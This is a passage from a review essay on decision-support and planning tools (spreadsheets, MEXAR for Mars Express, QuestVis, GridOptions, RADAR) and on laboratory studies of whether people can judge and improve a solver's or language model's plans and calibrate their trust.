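Either feature would list the options with a result for each, but the results could mislead. In the invented hospital, every patient who has surgery must also get rehabilitation. If surgery patients have worse fractures and recover more slowly, the past cases could make rehabilitation look harmful even if it helps. Several of the specialists with machine-learning experience pointed out that a correlation need not be a cause, and one refused to make some of the decisions for that reason. A forecasting model's what-if answers have this weakness whenever past choices depended on how serious the case was.

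Rizzi and colleagues also noticed that four specialists reached the right decision on one task by misreading a chart of how the explanation changed over time. The specialists had used only the latest point. The researchers would have missed this if they had only counted correct decisions. Six of the eight specialists wanted to know what an action cost before they would recommend it as a general rule, but the charts did not include costs.

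In the interviews, the specialists asked for what-if analysis, which is evidence that they lacked it. The interviews are weaker evidence that it would help, because Rizzi and colleagues did not build it and test whether it led to better decisions.

### Exploring alternatives in a spreadsheet

Many people already ask what-if questions at work without any special tool. In *What-if Analysis for Business Users*, Gathani, Liu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 managers from marketing, sales, product and operations. All of them used data to make decisions at least once a week, and none had formal training in data science or programming. The interviewers asked the managers about their own work and then about a standard task, in which a company that sells televisions divides its advertising budget among five channels.

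All 22 managers explored several scenarios before deciding, and 20 of them did so by changing inputs or targets and seeing how the rest changed. Seventeen wanted to know which inputs mattered most. About half wanted to compare the results of different analyses, which they found difficult and confusing. They did nearly all of this in spreadsheets, mainly Excel. Only one reported using Excel's more advanced functions, including Goal Seek, which searches for the input that produces a chosen result. That manager complained of having no time to set it up.

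The managers mostly wrote the formulas themselves. One marketing manager guessed that two paid advertisements plus one visit to the website add up to one full impression on a customer:

2 × advertisements + 1 × website visit = 1 impression

After looking at more data, the manager changed the formula so that an impression counted only if the customer also watched a video to the end. The manager then doubled the resources for paid advertisements and told the sales staff to steer customers to the website and the video.

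Here the manager who asks the what-if question also wrote the model, so they know what the formula leaves out and can change it within minutes. But the answers are no better than the guess the manager built into the model.

The advantage of knowing the model disappears when the author leaves. Another manager described enormous spreadsheets that someone had built 20 years earlier. Nobody could reproduce the process, and colleagues still had to contact the person who built them.

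All the managers reported a shortage of data analysts in their companies, and some said that analysts lacked knowledge of the business or that dealing with them created extra work. Most managers spent between one and four hours a day on analysis. They found the commercial tools expensive, hard to learn or too rigid, and they wanted a way to save an analysis and return to it later. One manager, with "900 problems happening all at once", had to commit to the first promising solution.

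Power-grid operators had a similar routine but better models. According to *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), they mostly used their experience to look for solutions by hand, then checked the chosen action in a simulation tool. They had to come up with an action themselves before the simulator could show whether it would work.

### What the managers did with a better tool

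Gathani and colleagues then built a prototype for the television task and brought the same 22 managers back to try it. A prediction model fitted to past weekly data replaced the managers' own formulas. The managers could change an input and see the predicted sales, have the software search for inputs that would reach a target, and set limits on those inputs. They had 25 minutes for ten small exercises, with help when they needed it.

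All 22 managers completed the exercises. They rated changing an input and watching the result as the most useful feature. Six needed guidance with the search for a target. The managers said such a tool would help them decide faster and with more confidence. They made similar choices, such as raising the price of the televisions and spending more on text-message advertising and less on newspaper advertising.

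Average sales in the data were about $96 million. When the software searched for the highest possible sales, it predicted $549 million with a price increase of almost 300%, but hardly anyone would buy a television at four times the old price. With the price increase capped at 10% to 15%, the software still predicted sales of $278 million, nearly three times the average.

The prototype displayed an accuracy score of 0.82 for its prediction model, where 1 is a perfect fit. A good fit to past weeks is weak evidence about prices far above those customers have paid. One manager pointed out that a price rise beyond some threshold would reduce demand, and that the model might not capture this. Limiting the price let the user remove the absurd result, but it did not correct the relationship between price and sales that had produced it.

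Gathani and colleagues did not test whether the chosen spending and prices would sell more televisions, so the managers' greater confidence is hard to count as a success. If the model was wrong about prices, making the managers faster and more certain could have made their decisions worse.

All the managers said that nobody should follow the predictions blindly, and the more experienced ones wanted to train junior colleagues not to. The managers also had trouble putting what they knew into the tool. One knew that the company had $5 million for advertising, but not how much each channel should be allowed to spend. Others wanted to include inflation, war or a pandemic, which the data did not cover. Gathani and colleagues acknowledge that the accounts of everyday work come from the managers themselves and that both parts of the study used a single business problem.

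### Planning aids for Mars Express

Mars Express is a European Space Agency (ESA) probe that began orbiting Mars around the start of 2004. It can't point its instruments at Mars and its antenna at Earth at the same time, so it stores its observations and sends them later. Its memory is divided into areas with fixed capacities, and once an area is full, new data overwrite the oldest. Mission planners therefore have to decide which data to send during each period of contact.

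*User Interaction with an Automated Solver* (Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues, 2004) describes MEXAR, a program that proposes a plan for these transmissions. The objective is a short delay between the end of an observation and the arrival of all its data on Earth. The planner picks one of two methods to produce a first plan and can then run another procedure to improve it. One screen shows the planned observations, the amount of data in the memory and the transmissions along the same time axis. Next to them is a table that resembles the spreadsheets the planners were used to.

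Cortellessa and colleagues report that this display was crucial in convincing ESA staff that the solver was working on exactly the problem they had. If so, it helped in a way that re-solving cannot, by letting the staff compare the program's description of the spacecraft with what they knew about it.

A second screen, the Solution Explorer, let the planner compare alternatives. The planner could save a plan, try to improve it with different settings, return to an earlier version and choose the best of the results. The developers made it mostly to show ESA what was possible, and they call it a proof of concept. If the planned observations produced too much data, the program's only remedy was to remove some of them and solve the problem again.

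The developers delivered MEXAR to ESA in May 2002 and describe the planners' reactions as quite positive. They could not run a usability test with mission planners, so they tested the program on two doctoral students and two research programmers who knew about planning software. These four liked the charts and used the table to check details, but they could not make sense of the solver's settings and preferred to choose among them at random.

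Someone who picks settings at random can still tell which of two plans is better by comparing their delays. But she doesn't learn what would happen if an observation moved or a contact period became shorter, because every plan is made for the same problem.

A successor, MEXAR2, went into daily use in February 2005. ISTC-CNR, the Italian research institute behind the program, says on an undated page, *Mars Express Data Planning Tool MEXAR2 Maintenance*, that ESA's operations centre still uses it every week to solve the transmission problem. The institute also lists its own work on the program, including updates to the planning model. Continued use and maintenance are good evidence that the program met a need, since the team had a manual method to fall back on.

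The benefits are less certain. ERCIM's *MEXAR2 Support to Space Mission Planners*, an article from a European research consortium, estimates that the program saved up to 50% of the time needed to produce plans. ESA's *Artificial intelligence boosts science from Mars* reports a 50% reduction in the team's workload and quotes the mission manager as saying that the loss of stored data had largely stopped. ESA's *MEXAR2 in action* (2008) reports a workload reduction of over 50%, which is a stronger claim than "up to 50%". All of these figures come from people who built, bought or promoted the program.

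The figures also don't separate the benefit of the solver from the benefit of exploring alternatives. *MEXAR2* reports that the planners use the program to explore alternative solutions and choose the most robust plan. ERCIM likewise reports that the program's speed lets them consider alternatives that avoid data loss. Both claims are plausible, but a solver that produced one good plan a week could save just as much time and data even if nobody compared plans.

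ESA would be in a good position to measure what the planners' exploration adds to the solver's own work, at least for data losses that the planning model can predict. It could record how often the planners reject the first plan and calculate how much data that plan would have lost.

### A tool that workshop leaders did not want

QuestVis let users explore a great many alternatives, which turned out to be a reason not to use it. It grew out of QUEST, a program for public workshops on the future of the Georgia Basin region in Canada. A trained leader helped a group of residents make up to 49 policy choices, such as those about waste or housing. QUEST then took about two minutes to predict 294 measures of life in the region forty years later, such as commuting time and the health of the salmon fisheries. One scenario took the group more than an hour, so a workshop usually covered only a few.

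In *Reflections on QuestVis*, Munzner, Barsky and Williams describe how they tried to make this faster. They reduced the 49 choices to the 11 most influential. Ten of these had three options and one had two, giving 3¹⁰ × 2 = 118,098 scenarios. They calculated all of them in advance and stored the results. A user could then change a policy and typically see all 294 measures update in less than a second.

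The first version also had a map that showed each scenario as a dot and was supposed to place similar scenarios close together. The modellers and workshop leaders who tried it saw an incomprehensible cloud of dots. The averages were also confusing. If wages rose and taxes fell, the average for the cost of living showed no change, although most people would welcome both.

In the second version, the researchers removed the map and let users mark each measure as good, bad or neutral. They also placed scenarios side by side, which worked for up to about a dozen. The workshop leaders and modellers found this version much easier to understand but remained uneasy about using it.

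Further discussion showed that this was because the researchers had wanted people to understand how policies and outcomes were connected across the whole model, while the workshop leaders wanted residents to talk about sustainability and change their behaviour. The leaders deliberately kept the discussion to a few important choices and results, and saw detailed exploration of the model as a distraction. The researchers stopped the project and never deployed QuestVis.

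One part of it survived. The company developing QUEST adopted the idea of calculating scenarios in advance and built its main product, MetroQuest, on a database of these scenarios. So the company wanted quick answers to what-if questions, even though the workshop leaders had no use for the detailed display.

Munzner and colleagues conclude that they had misunderstood what the users needed. That seems right for the workshop leaders, but the feedback came from people who built the model or led workshops, not from residents. A leader who picks the few results a group will discuss also decides which consequences it will overlook. That may be acceptable when the aim is a good discussion in an afternoon, but it would be harder to defend if the residents were supposed to check the model or approve a plan.

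### Suggested plans for a congested power grid

GridOptions is a more recent tool for professionals who make the decision themselves. It suggests ways for power grid operators to switch connections so that electricity takes other routes, which can sometimes relieve an overloaded line. Congestion, which occurs when power lines and other equipment approach or exceed their limits, is a growing concern for the Dutch grid operator TenneT. TenneT expects renewable generating capacity in the Netherlands to more than triple between 2022 and 2033.

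*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first decision-support tools of its kind in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving congestion and leaves the decision entirely to them. The tool has a simple interface and works separately from the other software in the room. The paper calls for connecting it to that software and extending it to cover different periods, from advance planning to real-time operation.

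GridOptions does part of the search for ideas that operators did themselves in 2020, which could help an operator who would not have thought of a particular switching action. It also changes what the operator has to ask. A list of plans shows how the suggestions differ, but an operator may want to know about an action that isn't on the list, or what would happen to a suggested plan if the wind forecast were wrong. A separate simulation tool remains useful for those questions.

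*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions showed even simple switching strategies could reduce congestion on a line by 10% to 20%. This is evidence that the tool's suggested actions can work, but it doesn't show how often operators choose them or whether operators would have found equally good actions by hand.

An operator might also accept a suggestion without checking it, and a good suggestion would still relieve the line just as much. To find out whether the list improves decisions, TenneT would need to compare what operators do with and without it in the same situations, including some where the suggested plans are poor.

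## Laboratory experiments on judging a plan's quality

In a laboratory, researchers can deliberately show people poor plans and see whether they notice. Liu and colleagues did this in their 2018 work on electricians' rounds, which included two experiments testing whether people's trust in a solver was calibrated. Calibrated trust matches the solver's actual quality, so people can fail either by trusting a poor solver or by distrusting a good one.

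The problems resembled the delivery problem described earlier, with electricians instead of vehicles and total distance as the objective. The solvers that participants rated only displayed routes prepared in advance. The researchers had searched for routes for up to 30 minutes per problem. The "good solver" showed the best routes they found, and the "poor solver" showed routes 30% worse.

### Watching the solver work

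The first experiment had 28 participants, mostly in their twenties. Half counted as experts because they knew something about optimisation or had come across routing problems. Everyone rated both solvers twice, once after seeing only the finished routes and once with a display of the solver's progress. The display animated the successively better routes next to a line chart of the falling distance. Participants scored the routes for four problems on a scale of 1 to 7, then answered seven questions about the solver, including how much they trusted it overall.

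Five of the 28 participants trusted the poor solver more than the good one without the display, compared with 13 with it. Six of those 13 were experts. Trust in the good solver hardly changed. When both solvers had the display, only 6 participants rated the poor solver's routes at least as good as the good solver's, so at least 7 of the 13 trusted the poor solver more despite giving its routes lower scores.

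The line chart probably contributed to this. One participant called the falling line "a sign that the optimisation is going in the right direction". The line did show that the last route was shorter than the first, but not how short a route could be. A lower bound would have given some idea of that, but the experiment did not include one. Liu and colleagues had also drawn all the lines with a similar slope, after people in a pilot judged solvers by how steeply the line fell.

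Participants reported understanding both solvers better with the display, so it would have seemed successful if the researchers had asked only about understanding.

### Changing the route

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues added a medium solver, whose routes were 15% worse than the good solver's. They divided 30 people into three groups of ten, each with five experts. Everyone saw six problems per solver and had up to five minutes for each problem.

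One group could only look at the routes. Another could drag a customer to a different place in a round or to a different electrician, and the screen showed the new distance at once. It also marked impossible schedules in red and let people return to earlier versions. The last group could do all this and also press a button that found the shortest order of visits for one electrician. The button did only a narrow kind of re-solving, since it never moved a customer to another electrician.

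Of the 10 people who could only look, 5 trusted the medium solver more than the good one, while nobody with the button did. Compared with people who could only look, those with the button trusted the good solver more and the medium solver less. People who edited by hand fell between the two groups. They clearly rated the good solver above the medium one, but their trust in each solver did not differ significantly from that of people who could only look.

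The poor solver got low ratings in all three groups, though 2 of the 10 people who could only look at the routes rated it above the good solver. Exploration therefore helped most with a moderate fault, which was hard to see without trying to improve the route.

Participants often did improve the routes:

| Solver | Routes improved per person, editing by hand | Routes improved per person, with the button | Average saving, with the button |
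|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 of 6 | 1 route in the whole group | 3.8% |
| Medium | 2.4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 7.7% |
| Poor | 3.6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 10.5% |

The button produced only 0.7 of the 3 improvements to the medium solver's routes and 2 of the 5 improvements to the poor solver's routes. People found the rest by dragging customers around.

Participants could learn that the solver was poor without finding a good route. If the good solver's route is 100 km, the poor solver's is 130 km, and a saving of 10.5% shortens it to about 116 km. The improved route is still about 16 km longer than the good solver's, but the saving is enough to show that something was wrong with the poor solver's route.

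Non-experts took significantly longer when they could change the routes. Experts took about the same time in every group, and among participants who could only look at the routes, experts spent longer than non-experts. Some of the benefit for non-experts may have come from studying the routes for longer. Researchers could test this by having people who can only look at the routes spend as much time on each one as people who can change them.

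### What success and failure show

Trying to improve a plan tests the solver. If the attempt succeeds, the plan was not the best available, as the proof about restricted problems showed. If it fails, the plan is more likely to be good, but how much more likely depends on how often such attempts would succeed with a worse plan.

In the group with the button, people improved about half of the medium solver's routes but only 1 of the good solver's 60. Suppose someone who performs like them thinks a route is equally likely to have come from either solver. If she fails to improve it, the probability that it came from the good solver rises from 50% to about 66%. If she also fails on a second route from the same solver, the probability rises to about 80%. One success would reduce it from 50% to about 3%, so she learns far more from finding an improvement than from failing to find one.

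Now suppose she would improve only one in twenty of the medium solver's routes. A failed attempt then raises the probability from 50% to just 51%, but she may still feel reassured. One participant in the experiment said that realising "you cannot actually find anything better" makes you believe the solver is good. That inference is reasonable with 15 customers, but with 500, most people would struggle to improve even a poor plan by hand.

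A re-solving tool can help only if it searches well. The button in the experiment always found the best order for one electrician because there were few enough orders to check them all. If a poor solver re-solves the whole plan, it may miss a better plan for the same reason as before, and the person would take its failure to find one as evidence that the original plan is good.

### How far the routing results carry

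With only ten people per group, a split as uneven as 5 and 0 would occur about 3% of the time even if the two groups were no different. Among people who have the button, the true share who trust the medium solver more could be as high as a quarter, since a group of ten would then include none of them about one time in twenty. The difference between 2 and 0 people who preferred the poor solver could easily be chance.

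Participants also had a single objective, and the screen showed its value for every route. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is less suitable when there are several objectives, or when users don't know enough about the problem to change a plan and compare the results.

In this experiment, only the solver had faults. If the planning model had contained an error, someone who tried several changes and found no improvement might have trusted a bad plan more than someone who had only looked at it. The experiment could not test this, but simulator studies have tested pilots with a faulty planning model.

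Participants lost nothing by trusting the wrong solver, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also rated three solvers one after another, whereas a dispatcher usually has only one and nothing to compare it with.

### Spotting a plan made for different priorities

In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) tested whether people notice an objective mismatch. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of decisions whose results depend partly on chance.) A robot had to deliver a package in a building quickly, with few collisions and without intruding on private areas. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices.

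In half of the scenarios, the route was the best one for the participant's prices. In the rest, the planner had used randomly chosen weights that did not match those prices, so its route was best for those weights instead.

All participants saw the route on a map, with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw one to three alternative routes. Each alternative was better on one of these measures and came with a statement of what it would gain and lose. The software found the alternatives by setting a limit on one measure, such as travel time, and solving the problem again. Participants could not ask for alternatives of their own.

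Suppose the robot's route takes 300 seconds with 0.8 expected collisions, and an alternative takes 240 seconds with 1.0. If a second costs $1 and a collision $100, the robot's route costs $380 and the alternative $340, so the robot's route is not the best. If a collision costs $500 instead, the totals are $700 and $740, and the alternative gives no reason to reject the robot's route. Showing people the alternative helps because they would otherwise have to imagine it before they could make this comparison.

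Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online and kept the data of the 99 who showed that they understood the task. Each of them judged three routes. For a typical participant and scenario, the statistical model implies the following shares of correct answers:

| Robot's route | Without alternatives | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Best at the participant's prices, so the right answer is yes | 68% | 89% |
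| Not the best, so the right answer is no | 44% | 75% |

The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high when people had the alternatives. At one point the paper wrongly describes this as people being 3.8 times as likely to be right. Without the alternatives, people did slightly worse than chance on the mismatched routes because they tended to accept those routes.

People who saw alternatives were also more confident, by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. People made more mistakes with mismatched routes than with matching ones but were no less confident, so those who missed a mismatch probably didn't sense that anything was wrong.

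This is good evidence that seeing alternatives helps people notice an objective mismatch, at least when they know their own priorities. The participants had their priorities in the form of a price list and could use a calculator. People at work rarely have such a list, and some work out what they want only as they look at plans. The software also showed at most three alternatives, so participants could miss a route that suited them better than any of those.

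### Experiments from 2025

Several newer experiments let people change a machine's plan or question it, though none directly replicates the routing study. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool for scheduling field workers on 28 employees of Terranova, which makes software for utilities. When a user changes the schedule by hand, the tool explains whether the change is good and why.

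The tool checks whether moving a job from the worker with the heaviest load to someone else, or swapping two jobs, would reduce that load. People made much the same moves by hand in the routing experiment. If a move helps, the schedule was not optimal, but even if none does, a better schedule that requires several changes at once may still exist. Leigh and colleagues report that the employees solved problems faster and more accurately with the tool than with conventional manual methods. This supports using the tool to find better schedules, but it doesn't show whether people could tell a good solver from a poor one.

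Two experiments with plans written by language models had less encouraging results. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. In one version, the participant picked a line of the plan, and the model rewrote the plan from there.

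Participants judged 69% of the plans correctly when they could have them rewritten and 76% when they could not. Their trust was 4.45 out of 7 after the rewrite, compared with 3.85 without this option. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that rewriting does harm, but it is a reason to worry that trust may have risen without any improvement in judgement.

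Correct judgements rose to 88% in another version, which included explanations. But the explanations told participants whether the plan was right before they decided. If a real tool could do this reliably, a person would hardly need to check the plan. We can therefore learn little from Chen and colleagues' result about explanations that leave the verdict to the user.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 248 people used a language-model assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three had faults. Some participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps of the plan, while others had to use it unchanged. Some could also approve or correct each action as the assistant carried it out.

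Involving people helped fix faulty plans and errors in carrying them out, but it did not make their trust better calibrated. It also demanded a lot of mental effort, lowered their confidence and made the plan worse in some tasks. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the assistant when it was wrong. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so its errors are a poor guide to those of current systems. A newer model that makes fewer errors could still write faulty plans that look plausible.

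One possible reason these results differ from the routing experiment's is that people got no dependable answer to "what if?" when they changed a plan. The routing software calculated the new distance correctly every time, so people could learn from an attempted improvement. Editing the assistant's plan changed its wording without showing whether the new version would work, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment the rewrite came from the same unreliable model as the original.

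### How to measure good judgement

It is tempting to count how often people accept a tool's plans, especially for a company that wants its staff to use the tool. The following constructed example has 100 plans, of which 50 are good and 50 are poor:

| Display | Good plans accepted | Poor plans accepted | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50% | 60% |
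| Plan with a progress chart | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 80% | 60% |
| Plan with what-if questions | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% | 90% |

The chart raises acceptance from 50% to 80% without improving people's judgement. They accept more good and poor plans alike, and over-reliance increases because they accept 35 poor plans instead of 20. With the what-if questions, people still accept 50% of the plans but make far fewer mistakes. Similarly, the percentages above imply that people accepted about 62% of the robot routes without alternatives and 57% with them, so the acceptance rate alone would have hidden almost all of the improvement.

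The share of correct decisions can also mislead, because it depends on how many plans are good. If 90 of the 100 plans were good and people behaved as in the table, correct decisions would rise from 60% with the plan alone to 84% with the chart, but someone who accepted every plan would be correct 90% of the time. A study should therefore report separately how many good plans people accept and how many poor ones they reject.

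To test whether people can judge a plan's quality, researchers have to know which plans are poor, so they usually plant the faults themselves. The design must not accidentally reveal which plans are faulty. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) describes a careful version with travel plans. In every case, only Plan A meets the traveller's original request. Sometimes Plan B makes up for this by offering something the traveller values. At other times, what it offers doesn't matter to the traveller, so Plan A is better. Participants therefore can't do well by always choosing the plan that follows the request.

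The kind of fault also affects how often people miss it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of the reasoning that language models give for their answers, measured how often people missed a planted error and still reported high trust in the model or high agreement with it. The rate was 35% to 42% when the model had left something out, but only 9% to 14% when it had contradicted itself or made something up. The study did not test plans, but a missing constraint is also an omission, so a test that plants only visible clashes could overestimate how well people check plans.

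Trust ratings are useful only alongside a measure of actual quality. In a study by He and colleagues, participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a plan that experts had scored 5 out of 5 or distrusted one with a lower score. This measure is simple, but it treats a plan with one wrong detail the same as a plan that misses the point of the task. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a test with images of skin lesions, participants estimated the quality of each prediction and earned a bonus for accurate estimates, so they gained nothing by claiming more or less trust than they had.

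*CRiDiT* (2026) presents a testbed, tried out with 15 people, that calculates the gap between the machine's trustworthiness and the person's trust at each decision. The accuracy of this gap depends on how accurately the machine is scored. If its score is too high, the testbed will record healthy scepticism as a lack of trust.

Experiments should also compare people's confidence with whether their answers are correct. Sukkerd and colleagues scored each answer from −4 to +4 by taking the person's confidence rating and making it negative if the answer was wrong. Showing people alternatives raised the average score by 1.72 points. Someone who is always certain but right only half the time would average zero.

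Satisfaction is a much weaker measure. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues showed 29 experienced roboticists four explanations of a robot's planned movements or of a failure to plan them. Median satisfaction with each explanation was 6 out of 7. One explanation was that the planner would have found the user's route if it had searched for 30 seconds instead of 10. That could help someone notice a planner that stops too early, but the roboticists rated only the explanations, not the quality of the plans.

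Experiments need to report time alongside accuracy, because people may judge better just by working longer. People can spend five minutes on each route in a laboratory, and perhaps in a planning office the day before. A dispatcher with forty routes to approve would need more than three hours at that pace, and might go back to accepting most of them at a glance.

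## Laboratory experiments on improving a plan through questions

Someone who notices that a plan is poor, as people did in the routing experiment, still has to find a good one. To test whether exploration improves the final plan, researchers need a way to score it, so most of the experiments in this section gave participants points to collect or rules to satisfy.

### Steering a solver towards better routes

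In *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001) divided the work of planning truck deliveries between a person and a solver. Each problem had 100 customers and a starting plan that the solver had already improved as far as simple changes allowed. The person marked each customer high, medium or low. The solver could then move only customers marked high, and only to routes with no customers marked low. It searched for up to two minutes and made the best change it found.

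The three participants had each already used the system for at least eight hours. Each worked on ten plans. The researchers chose the plans so that the solver alone could improve half of them in two minutes. With a person directing it, the solver improved 19 of the 30. The directed searches were clearly ahead of the solver alone for all three participants in the first 30 to 40 seconds, but after two minutes only one participant's searches were still ahead on average. A likely reason is that a narrow search quickly finds the improvements in the chosen area but never covers the rest.

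Scott and colleagues also tested two parts of the person's job separately. When participants had to identify customers who could be moved to improve the plan, 16%, 19% and 9% of their picks were right, compared with 11% for random picks. They found this task very frustrating. They were better at deciding when to stop a search. On average, they stopped after just under a minute and got 74% to 81% of the improvement that two minutes would have produced. Stopping every search at 60 seconds would have produced 68%.

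After two hours of training, two novices then did about 40 trials each. Their directed searches improved 68% of the plans, compared with 56% for the solver alone. The two often did well on different plans, which suggests that several people could find more improvements than one.

The samples are tiny, and the two-minute limit didn't include the time people spent studying the plan and marking customers. Scott and colleagues say the results don't prove that human guidance is better than automatic search, because a program might learn to choose the customers just as well. Computers have also become much faster since 2001, and a person's ability to spot promising areas is less useful when the solver can search everywhere in the same time.

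The participants were trying to improve the same objective that the solver was optimizing, which the screen displayed. They didn't need to know any facts about the deliveries beyond those in the planning model, so the experiment could not show the benefit of such knowledge.

### Checking and completing a study plan

In *RADAR*, Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020) describe a planning aid for fire chiefs. Fire chiefs are hard to recruit for experiments, so the researchers tested the aid's main features on university students, using a similar program called iPass. The students had to plan a graduate degree for an invented student. The requirements included 30 credits, three courses in a specialisation, a committee chair who worked in that specialisation, and a thesis defence in the last semester.

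One aid, validation, checked the student's draft and explained which rule it broke. The other, suggestion, kept the student's choices and had the planner fill in the rest, which is a form of re-solving. The experiment had 56 participants in four equal groups. One group had both aids, one had only validation, one had only suggestion, and one had neither. Even the group with neither aid could press a button to learn whether a plan was valid, but not what was wrong with it. Each participant had 20 minutes to make each of two plans.

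Grover, Sengupta and colleagues report in *iPass* that students with both aids finished each plan significantly faster than students with neither. Students with only one aid were not significantly faster. One aid may still save some time, because 14 people per group are too few to detect a modest saving.

Students with both aids also got significantly faster between the first plan and the second. Those with only validation got faster too, though the evidence for this is weaker. Grover and colleagues think the error messages taught students the rules. Students could also ask the program to explain its suggestions, but those with only suggestions did so 0.14 times on average, and those with both aids 0.91 times.

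Satisfaction with the first plan was lowest in the group with no aids. Six of the 14 students with only validation said they were happy with their plan, as did half of those with only suggestion and half of those with both aids. Adding validation to suggestion therefore did little to raise satisfaction.

Grover and colleagues say that many students without aids failed to produce a valid plan, but they don't say how many. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the aids improved the plans as well as saving time. The researchers also didn't score the valid plans, so a student who accepted the planner's first suggestion was treated the same as one who looked for courses that suited the invented student better.

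The *RADAR* article describes the comparison as one with expert planners who had no support. This overstates the students' expertise, because only 18 of the 56 had ever submitted a study plan, and the program's rules differed considerably from the university's. Experienced students were not significantly faster than beginners, and when the program offered only suggestions, they were slower, perhaps because they followed the university's rules instead of the program's.

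### Reading a contrast plan as a preference

RADAR-X, a later version of the fire chief's program, lets the chief enter a contrast plan. In an example from Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues' *RADAR-X*, the program proposes sending small fire engines and having the chief address the media. The chief's contrast plan adds big engines and a social media post. In the planning model, each addition conflicts with something already in the proposed plan. RADAR-X first shows the chief a rule that makes the contrast plan impossible.

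It then treats the contrast plan as evidence of a preference that the chief has not stated. The chief presumably asked about big engines because they matter. The program has three ways to use this evidence:

- It finds a plan that keeps as many of the requested actions as possible.
- It shows the chief each conflict set and asks which action to drop.
- It shows the largest combinations of requested actions that fit together and lets the chief pick one.

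The first method requires the least from the chief but can leave out the changes the chief asked for. In the example, no plan can include more than two of the four requested actions. The program keeps the small engines and the media address, which were in its original proposal, and drops both of the chief's additions. The other methods avoid this by letting the chief choose. Each took about 30 seconds to compute the options for this small example.

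A contrast plan can also be a poor guide to what someone wants. A chief might ask about big engines just to check that the program has considered them, without wanting them in the plan. Or she might ask because she doesn't know that the two kinds can't go out together, and drop the idea once she learns the rule.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether people would use contrast plans at all, in an experiment with 35 students. The students chose a plan for a simple delivery problem and then saw the program's plan, which looked impossible because the researchers had withheld some of the rules. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 chose to ask why the program had not proposed their own plan, and the other 20 asked why it had proposed its plan rather than any other. The researchers did not test whether the three methods lead to better plans.

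This 38% is far below the nearly 90% of questions that Krarup and colleagues classed as contrastive. But they also counted questions that only implied an alternative, while these students had to pick between two prepared questions. The students had no stake in the deliveries, and experts with strong views might ask about their own plan more often.

Students who learned the missing rules one at a time accepted the program's plan more often than those who learned them all at once (83% versus 42%). But the students chose which kind of explanation they received, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The program's plan was also always right under the full rules, so higher acceptance could mean either that the students understood the rules better or just that they had become easier to persuade.

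### Answers about conflicting goals, compared with none

Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, tested whether it helps to know which goals conflict. Participants chose goals for two delivery trucks, such as taking a package to a certain house or using the same truck for two packages. The planner produced a plan that met those goals, if one existed. Each goal was worth 1 to 3 points, and participants had ten rounds to collect as many points as they could.

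The six participants were planning researchers from the group that built the tool. Three of them could ask why a plan did not meet a particular goal, and the answer listed the goals they would have to give up to meet it. All three reached 9 points, in 6.3 rounds on average. The other three, who could not ask questions, averaged 7.3 points. One of them quit after five rounds, and the other two used all ten and averaged 8.5 points.

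Eifler and Hoffmann warn against reading much into such small numbers. The experiment was more useful for improving the tool. Almost everyone began by choosing goals that could not all be met, and most participants complained that they couldn't ask why, because the tool answered questions only about an existing plan.

Two years later, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, reported a much larger comparison with people recruited online. By then the tool could answer that question. Each of the three tasks had 100 participants, half of whom could ask questions. Everyone had 30 minutes and could earn a bonus for a high score.

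| Task | Goals | Conflict sets | Did people with questions score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package deliveries | 15 | 37 | Yes, significantly from 15 minutes on |
| A parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | Yes, significantly throughout |
| A Mars rover's observations | 14 | 102 | Slightly, but not significantly |

In the rover task, participants who could ask questions did better at first, but the others had nearly caught up by the end. Participants who had already done another task with the tool did better than newcomers, so the rover task may have been too complicated for people who were still learning to use the answers. Among returning participants, the gap between those who could ask questions and those who couldn't was wider, but still not statistically significant.

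This is the most direct evidence that answers about conflicts help people find better plans. It is weakened because the researchers removed people who could ask questions but never did, and had no equivalent way to remove uninterested people from the group that could not ask. This removed a quarter of first-time users.

Suppose, for example, that three quarters of the people in each group are keen and score 70% of the maximum, while the rest are half-hearted and score 50%. Both groups average 65%. If the half-hearted people ask no questions and the researchers remove them from only one group, that group's average rises to 70%. The questions would then appear to add five percentage points even if the answers helped nobody. Keeping everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to would have avoided this problem.

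In an earlier version of the study with 40 people per task, Eifler and colleagues describe a progress bar that showed participants the highest possible score. Participants could see at any moment that a better plan existed and roughly how much better it was. Planners at work have to decide when to stop looking without that information.

Participants who couldn't ask questions wrote down what they would have liked to know. About 16% of their responses mentioned conflicts between goals. Another 14% were about the planning model, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. Answers about conflicts between goals would not have helped with these questions.

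### A menu compared with a conversation

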